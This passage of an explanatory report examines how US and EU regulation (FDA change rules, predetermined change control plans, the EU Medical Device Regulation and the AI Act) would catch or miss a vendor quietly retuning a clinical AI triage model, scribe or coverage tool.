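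The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that hospitals without automated monitoring can get equivalent assurance from smaller, targeted manual reviews. That seems optimistic for subtle changes, since a small random sample can easily include none of the affected patients.

Small hospitals can save more by sharing the work. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* describes imaging networks in England in which one hospital trust managed the contract and the others agreed to adopt it. A group like this could negotiate one set of terms, pay one inspector and test each release once. Each member could then compare hashes to confirm that it was running the software the group had tested. Each hospital would still have to check its own settings and replay some of its own cases, because the software might work differently on its patients.

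## What US rules require when a clinical AI system changes

US law imposes duties that apply whatever a hospital's contract says, but most of them depend on whether the product is a medical device.

### Which products are medical devices

The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress narrowed that scope in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law now excludes software for a health facility's administrative support, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data.

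It also excludes some decision support software. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information about the patient, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exclusion. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. It still doubts that a professional can independently review a recommendation that needs an immediate response.

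A triage model could qualify for the exclusion or count as a device. The nurse may overrule it, which favours the exclusion. But the nurse may have to decide quickly and may not be able to see how the model turned vital signs into a triage level, which favours treating it as a device. The vendor makes the first judgement about which applies.

Scribes mostly produce records, and *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, suggests they may not be devices. Billing software is more clearly not a device, because its purpose is administrative. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The vendor of a tool that is not a device needs no FDA permission to change it and files no device reports. But a new feature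 can change the tool's status. If a scribe began suggesting diagnoses to doctors, that function would have to meet the decision-support conditions or comply with device law.

One article reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and quotes a health department spokesperson as saying that none of them uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as using generative AI. It describes the product as having a conversational interface and a fixed internal protocol.

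### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The maker must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval instead, and their makers generally need permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

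The maker decides whether a software change requires a submission to the FDA, using a series of questions in the agency's 2017 guidance. A change made only to strengthen security, or to return the device to its cleared specification, usually doesn't require one. A change usually does if it could significantly affect clinical performance or if it creates a risk of serious harm without an adequate safeguard.

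In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients a week, the higher threshold cut sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent. If the triage model is a 510(k) device, the vendor would probably need a new submission, because the change affects the task the FDA cleared the model to perform.

The vendor might disagree, perhaps because it told the FDA only that sensitivity would be at least 80 percent, or because the cleared product lets each hospital choose a threshold within a range. If the vendor concludes that it needs no submission, it records its reasons in an internal memo, known in the industry as a letter to file. It doesn't have to send a copy to the FDA or the hospital.

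### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

A maker can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second gives the methods for developing and testing each one, including the results it must achieve before release. The third weighs the benefits and risks.

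The maker can release an update without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the maker follows the plan's methods. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes an FDA example in which a maker may retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. The vendor in the triage example could also describe its raised threshold as a reduction in false alarms. But the plan should require the maker to check that other measures haven't got worse, and the drop in sensitivity ought to fail that check.

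How far performance can fall depends on which version each update is compared with. If a plan lets sensitivity fall by up to two percentage points from the previous version, five updates could take it from 90 to 80 percent, each within the limit. If the plan compared every update with the original version instead, the second two-point drop would exceed the limit. The FDA asks makers to assess the combined effect of their planned changes, which should lead a careful reviewer to insist on comparing each update with the original.

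The FDA recommends that the labelling say the device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). After an update, the labelling should describe the change, summarise current performance and the data behind the change, and explain how users will be told about modifications, for example through a version history. The device's public summary should list the planned changes and the performance requirements. A hospital can read that summary before buying to learn what the vendor may later alter without seeking further permission.

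These are mostly recommendations, though the FDA can require particular labelling or notices for a given plan. Makers may leave out trade secrets. The recommendations also let makers choose what to emphasise, as with the Cleveland calcium-scoring tool, which its vendor had updated under a PCCP.

### Records, reports and inspections

If the triage vendor raised the threshold without a submission or a PCCP, other device rules might still bring the change to light.

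| Duty | Deadline | Would it reveal the raised threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker records the change in its quality system | When it makes the change | Only to someone who inspects the records |
| Maker reports deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA | Usually 30 days | Only if someone connects a patient's harm with the model |
| Hospital reports deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker | 10 working days | Same limitation |
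| Maker reports corrections and removals that reduce a health risk | 10 working days | Probably not when the threshold goes up |

Under the last duty, a vendor that raises the threshold to shorten queues has nothing to report, because it isn't correcting a health risk. If it later lowers the threshold because patients came to harm, it probably has to report that. The FDA might therefore first hear of the original change when the vendor reverses it.

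Adverse event reports are also a weak signal. A nurse may know that a patient with sepsis waited four hours, but not that the old version would have flagged that patient. Staff who don't suspect the software have no reason to report it.

The maker's quality records hold better evidence, since they should show what it changed, how it tested the change and who approved it. US quality rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, and FDA inspectors can now also ask for internal audit reports, which the old rules let makers withhold. But the FDA schedules inspections by risk, so years can pass between them, and inspectors read only a sample of the files.

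The case of iRhythm, which makes a wearable heart monitor called the Zio AT, shows how much inspections can uncover and how slow they can be. FDA inspectors visited the company in the summer of 2022, and the agency sent a warning letter in May 2023. It objected that iRhythm had marketed the monitor for high-risk patients who needed near real-time monitoring, a use the FDA had not cleared, and had changed the device without the required submissions. It also faulted the company's reporting of adverse events. One underlying problem was that the monitor stopped transmitting heart rhythms after a set number of transmissions.

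The inspectors worked from the company's own files and complaints. iRhythm had documented some design changes only in letters to file. It later submitted those changes to the FDA, which cleared them in 2024. In its letter, the FDA did not accuse iRhythm of secretly giving the monitor a new objective. But the case does show that a maker's internal decision not to submit a change can go unchallenged until someone reads the record of it.

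### Monitoring policy in December 2026

The FDA can find a covert change more easily if somebody regularly measures the product's performance after sale, but it has no general rule requiring this for AI devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, which encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance. *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (Nichols, 2025) lists this draft alongside the PCCP guidance.

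In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in practice. The request attributes changes in performance to clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure, which are all sources of drift. FDA also asked what triggers a closer evaluation, but none of its questions concerns a maker that alters its product without telling users.

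More than 100 people and organisations replied, and MedTech Dive describes a three-way split. The device industry group AdvaMed said existing quality rules were enough and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that locked models, which do not change by themselves, might need no monitoring after sale. A vendor can still change a locked model's threshold whenever it likes, so this argument is weak for retuning, though it may be reasonable for continuous learning.

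The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to make manufacturers monitor their products, because many hospitals lack the staff to do it. It suggested focusing the monitoring on tools for diagnosis and treatment rather than decision support or administrative tools, which would leave out scribes and billing software. The American College of Surgeons also thought vendors should do this work. Patients asked for more openness, and Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted manufacturers to disclose when they update their models.

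Having vendors monitor their own systems could help catch drift. But a vendor that deliberately made a covert change already knows about it, and its own monitoring won't inform anyone else.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also ordered the FDA to assess its authority over the performance of AI devices after deployment, including whether it needs new powers, and to report within 90 days of its 2026 funding becoming law.

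### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's most detailed ideas about monitoring concern generative AI and appear in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions and no legal force. The agency does not address whether it already has the power to do what the paper describes.

One question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics lists the options for that monitoring. The maker could periodically repeat the product's original benchmark tests and compare the results with the thresholds the product had to meet before authorisation. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, or the maker could watch for drift.

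The benchmarks would test the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, not the foundation model alone, so repeating them could reveal a harmful system prompt as well as a new model. They would also count errors in both directions, so a tool would score lower if it sent everyone to the emergency department or sent home people who needed care. A vendor who retuned a tool for throughput would risk failing the repeat test only if the effect were large enough to breach the threshold.

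Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls on product changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before release. The FDA also asks how a device maker should detect an update by its foundation model's supplier. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics proposed one such technical control in 2024, a nightly performance test to catch a cloud supplier changing the model without notice.

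The master file would be voluntary, and device makers could refer to it with the model developer's permission. It could include training data, known failures and a commitment to notify others of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a supplier that prefers to change its model quietly is the least likely to file voluntarily.

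*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a gap in the present rules. Makers must verify a released product again when they change its design, but a generative product's performance may shift without any discrete change by the maker. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. The FDA has said before that evidence gathered after sale could make up for uncertainty beforehand, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept that exchange.

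The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the comments conflict. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers lobbied for technology companies to be responsible for the products' safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the FDA to first decide whether a function is legally a device, then test specific tasks instead of general competence. It also wants the rules to weigh both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

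Third-party testing is also disputed. The FDA asks whether independent bodies could run some of the benchmarks. AdvaMed had objected in earlier comments, described in RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*, that outside quality laboratories might duplicate the agency's work and misjudge products whose context they didn't understand. A laboratory could misjudge how a triage tool fits into one department, but it needs much less knowledge of the setting to compare a product's answers before and after an update.

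Binding policy is probably a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue its main guidance until years later, although the FDA authorised the first PCCPs in 2020. The health department says the 2026 paper will inform future guidance. MedTech Dive mentions only one related item on the device centre's list of guidance in development for the fiscal year, and it is about evidence for digital mental health devices.

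### Transparency rules for record systems

A different part of the health department certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need a certified system to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive decision support tool with a certified system has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, measures of its performance, and how often the developer checks and updates it. The developer must keep this information current.

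This rule can cover software that is not a medical device. If a health record vendor raised the threshold of its own triage model and sensitivity fell, the published figures should change too. A hospital that saved the figures each month could compare them. But the rule doesn't cover a tool that the hospital buys separately and connects on its own, and it doesn't require the vendor to publish every threshold or prompt.

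In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut to certification rules. It argued that they burdened developers and brought users little benefit. The argument about users has some merit, since few clinicians probably read 31 items about a prediction model. But a saved card, like the contract notices described earlier, is useful to an investigator because it records a stated purpose that later tests may contradict.

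### False claims and coverage decisions

The False Claims Act matters most for products outside device law. It applies when someone knowingly causes the government to pay a false bill, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Investigators can demand internal documents before filing suit, such as emails about why a vendor changed a scribe's coding prompts. An employee who reports a scheme can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered. But the act requires a false claim, and a triage model that makes the wrong patients wait may harm them without causing one.

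Medicare's rules for insurers cover how they make decisions rather than which software they use. Since 2024, private Medicare plans have had to judge whether care is necessary from the individual patient's circumstances. Medicare told them that year that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end payment based on the prediction alone. A doctor or other suitable professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

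These rules would forbid the use of nH Predict that the plaintiffs allege, but they don't require an insurer to announce that it has retuned a program. Insurers must also now publish their prior authorization results each year, but they report figures for all services combined, so a sharp rise in refusals of nursing care could again go unnoticed.

Medicare itself has started to use such software. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states in which technology companies help review certain treatments under traditional Medicare and receive a share of the spending they prevent. Only clinicians may refuse a request, but the payment terms still give the companies a reason to send more requests for review, much as some of EviCore's contracts did.

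Some states give regulators stronger powers. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a licensed professional, not an AI tool, must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must also review their tools' performance periodically and let the state inspect the tools. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make such refusals and lets its insurance commissioner inspect these systems at any time.

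The requirement for a human decision would do little about EviCore's dial, because doctors already issued the final denials. The inspection powers are more useful, since a regulator could ask for every value the dial's cut-off had held and when it changed. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly, or to most matters in private Medicare plans, so many patients fall outside them.

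### A change that stays within the limits

The hardest case for all these rules is a change that leaves the overall figures alone. Suppose the triage vendor retrains its model, and both versions catch 45 of the 50 urgent patients each week:

| Urgent patients | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 likely to need a long stay | 18 (90%) | 15 (75%) |
| 30 likely to need a short stay | 27 (90%) | 30 (100%) |
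| All 50 | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |

The new version favours patients who will free their beds quickly. If a PCCP allowed retraining and set a limit only on overall sensitivity, the vendor could release this update legally. The update would also pass a repeated benchmark with the same limit, and the performance figure on a model card could stay the same.

Checks on subgroups might help. The FDA asks makers to consider race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, among other things. Expected length of stay isn't on that list, but older patients tend to stay longer, so a test by age might pick up part of the effect. The maker would still have to set a limit for each age group, and the figures for small groups would be uncertain.

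Of the FDA's tools, an inspection is the most likely to expose the change, because the design records should show which label the vendor trained on. California and Texas have powers that could expose the same kind of change in coverage software. In both cases, an official has to know which file to request. Anyone may report a suspected breach of device law to the FDA, so a hospital that has replayed its stored cases can help the agency work out which file that is. A list of the patients who lost their flags is more useful to an inspector than a complaint that the queue feels different.

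## What EU rules require when a clinical AI system changes

Two EU laws can apply when a vendor changes a clinical AI system. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties won't apply to clinical products until December 2027 at the earliest. A European hospital that suspects a covert change today therefore has to rely mostly on the MDR.

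The MDR sorts devices into classes from I, the lowest risk, to III. Makers can certify most class I software themselves. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a member state has authorised to assess devices. A model that sorts emergency patients would probably fall in class IIb, the second highest. An AI product that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs a notified body, according to joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and the MDCG, a group of national device authorities (MDCG, 2025). Makers of most medical AI will therefore have to follow both laws.

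### Surveillance and change approval under the MDR

A manufacturer must write a surveillance plan for each device, setting out what data it will collect after sale and which results would make it reassess the benefits and risks. If a triage vendor's plan calls for a review whenever sensitivity falls below 85 percent, the drop from 90 to 80 percent in the hypothetical hospital should trigger one. If the plan tracked only overall accuracy, the vendor would record an improvement instead.

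The manufacturer summarises its findings in a periodic safety update report, at least once a year for class IIb and every two years for class IIa. For most software, it gives the report to the notified body, and to national authorities if they ask. The report must describe corrective actions, but raising a threshold to shorten queues isn't a corrective action, so the manufacturer might leave it out.

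Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national authority, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm. An incident also counts as serious if it might have led to such harm, so a heart attack that the AI missed but a nurse caught in time could qualify. However, manufacturers can only report incidents they hear about. The MDR requires member states to encourage hospital staff to report incidents, and only some countries make reporting mandatory for staff.

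The manufacturer must file a trend report if less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than expected and this could alter the balance of benefit and risk. A doubling of missed patients seems to qualify. Suppose 20 hospitals like the hypothetical one received the update, and missed urgent patients rose from 100 to 200 a week. If staff linked only one miss in 100 to the software and reported it, the vendor's count would rise from one a week to two, which could look like chance for the first few weeks.

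The notified body must also approve an update before release if it has certified the device's own technical file and the change could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The MDR requires that individual certificate mainly for class III devices and some implants. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the maker's quality system and reads the technical files of a sample of products. The maker must tell it about substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices, and their contract may require notice of other changes. Even so, the notified body may never have read the triage model's file, and the vendor may decide that a new threshold needs no approval.

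### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, must put the system through a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

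Raising a triage threshold could affect compliance, because a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and its instructions must state its accuracy. If the instructions give a sensitivity of 90 percent and raising the threshold lowers it to 80 percent, the instructions are no longer correct.

The rule about purpose is less useful against covert changes because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that secretly retunes a model for throughput will not change those texts, so the model's documented purpose will still be to rank patients by urgency. A sales brochure that promised shorter queues after the update would be useful evidence against the vendor.

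Changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance are exempt from a new assessment, much as under a PCCP in the United States. The exemption is written for systems that continue to learn after sale, though the definition of substantial modification also excludes other foreseen changes. MDCG says that a change covered by the exemption also does not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR. A single plan could therefore allow an update without a new assessment under either the AI Act or the MDR.

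This gives vendors a reason to write broad plans. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a think tank with input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who bears the burden of reassessing the system. A triage vendor could list every threshold between 5 and 25 percent as a planned setting. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 percent would then need no new assessment, unless the notified body had insisted on a narrower range or a minimum sensitivity.

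Schnurr also describes borderline cases. In one, a company lowers the cut-off of a recruitment tool on the vendor's settings page, which may shift the risks without altering any code or training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying foundation model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment covered. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

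Under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could become the provider without realising it if its IT team raised the threshold beyond the range that the vendor had assessed.

### Two tests for one update

MDCG treats substantial modification as a concept of its own, separate from the MDR's test for changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, advises manufacturers to assess every change under both laws. The results can differ, as these hypothetical unplanned changes show:

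| Change to a device containing AI | New approval under the MDR? | Substantial modification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, with sensitivity down to 80% | Probably, if the notified body certified the device's own file | Probably |
| Same scores, but the software stops keeping logs | Probably not | Probably, since the Act requires logs |
| New sensor casing that could irritate skin, same AI | Probably, if the notified body certified the device's own file | Probably not |

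A vendor that checked an update only against device law could therefore miss a duty under the AI Act.

### Logs, documentation and monitoring

A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, partly so that investigators can trace risks and substantial modifications. Providers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a vendor changed a threshold in January and the hospital became suspicious in September, January's logs might be gone. The Act also doesn't specify that a triage log must include the threshold or the software version, so a hospital should ask for both in its contract.

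The technical documentation is more useful to an investigator. It must cover what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevant changes made during its life, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the earlier example, the vendor that retrained its triage model to favour patients with short stays while overall sensitivity stayed at 90 percent would have to document the new objective or keep a false record. National authorities can demand this documentation and the training and test data. They can also demand the source code if other checks have proved insufficient.

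The provider must also monitor the system's performance after sale. MDCG says the main requirement the AI Act adds to the MDR's monitoring rules is to detect interactions with other AI systems, where relevant. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm threshold on the ward. Patients with low scores get a looser threshold, to reduce alarm fatigue. The vendor of the first system then releases a planned recalibration that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

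Replaying stored cases through the ward system alone would not reveal this problem, because the stored inputs contain the old risk scores. The hospital would have to run the cases through both systems in turn.

A change can also come from a supplier. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company that supplies its AI model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Once the high-risk duties apply, breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The rule doesn't mention notice of updates, but the vendor of a chat-based triage tool could reasonably argue that it needs it to comply.

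### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital must assign trained staff to oversee the system and must monitor it according to the vendor's instructions. The monitoring duty is light if those instructions specify little monitoring.

If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people at risk, it must stop and promptly inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority. It doesn't have to prove that the vendor changed anything. A replay showing that urgent patients had lost their flags could be reason enough.

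After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the vendor first and then the authority. A hospital that suspects a covert change should save its logs, outputs and current settings before telling the vendor, because the vendor might reverse the change immediately.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties described above. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the duties to start only once technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

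| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to identify AI Act duties that it can limit because product law already matches them |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, a list that includes emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in medical devices |
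| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A triage model that is also a medical device appears to fall under both starting dates. The Omnibus requires the vendor to follow the assessment in device law but doesn't expressly settle which date applies. MDCG had already taken the view that the device rules alone should prevail for such products, which points to August 2028.

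MDCG's guidance gives an outdated start date, 2 August 2027, for the duties on medical devices, and applies them to every individual copy sold from then on. OpenRegulatory still gave that date in August 2026, three weeks after the Omnibus was published. Under the Omnibus, a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until the vendor significantly changes the design.

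A vendor with an older triage model has a reason to call its changes minor, because announcing a significant change would bring the model under the full AI Act. The vendor could also argue that a new threshold is a setting and doesn't change the design.

### The proposal to take devices out of the AI Act

Device makers wanted to avoid dealing with two laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the trade associations MedTech Europe and BVMed campaigned to have the AI requirements applied through device law alone. The European Parliament supported a version of this, but the final Omnibus made this change only for machinery.

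In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The proposal is still pending.

The main argument against it appears in the Omnibus itself, where the EU's legislators wrote that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements product law without duplicating it. MDCG similarly notes that the MDR does not explicitly address such risks.

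Industry's complaint about duplication is strongest for surveillance, which both the AI Act and the MDR require. It is weaker for logs, for the written record of what a system optimises for, and for the hospital's duties as deployer, because the MDR has no close equivalent of any of them. The Commission must write the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents into machinery law. Deployers' duties are not on that list. If medical devices followed the same pattern, the hospital's duty to suspend a risky system could disappear unless legislators added it to device law.

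### A triage threshold raised for throughput

Suppose the vendor in the running example raises its threshold in 2029, and both laws apply in full.

| Who | When the vendor must tell them |
|---|---|
| Notified body | Before release, if the change needs approval under the MDR or is a substantial modification |
| National authority | After a serious incident or a significant trend, or if the vendor finds that the system presents a risk |
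| Hospital | When the instructions change, for example because the stated accuracy is no longer true |
| Patients | No general duty to tell them about an update |

MDCG expects makers to communicate updates to hospitals and notified bodies "as necessary", which leaves the vendor some discretion. If the vendor decides that the change is minor, it might not tell any of them in advance. If it later reversed the change because patients had come to harm, it would have to report the reversal, as in the United States, and send hospitals a safety notice.

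A regulator who suspected the change could demand the surveillance plan, the technical documentation, the tests run before release, and the vendor's reasons for not seeking a new assessment. The regulator could compare the old and new settings with the logs to find out when the threshold changed, if the logs recorded it, and could also check whether the risk assessment considered the extra missed patients.

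The vendor probably couldn't avoid the high-risk category by presenting the update as an efficiency feature. Under the Omnibus, parts of a product used only for non-safety aspects of "service efficiency" are not safety components, which can keep them out of that category. But the exception doesn't cover AI whose failure would endanger health, and a triage model that is itself a medical device can be high-risk without being a safety component.

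### A scribe retuned for billing

An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises a consultation often falls outside both laws. It usually isn't a medical device if it has no medical purpose of its own. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not drafting notes or suggesting billing codes.

The vendor could therefore instruct the scribe to list every chronic condition mentioned, without seeking approval from a notified body or telling a regulator. The AI Act would not require the vendor to log the change or document what the scribe now optimises for. The financial motive exists in Europe too, since many countries pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group.

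The GDPR still limits how the vendor can reuse patients' data. The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated text may also cover some drafts, but a mark would not reveal a change in billing. An insurer or health service that suspected inflated bills would have to rely on its contracts, fraud law and audits that compare recordings with bills.

As under US law, the scribe could become a medical device if it began suggesting diagnoses. Some simpler products might qualify as class I devices, whose makers must monitor them and report serious incidents but generally don't need a notified body. Those duties concern harm to health. The vendor might have to report a false diagnosis the scribe added if it led another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug, but not if it only raised the bill.
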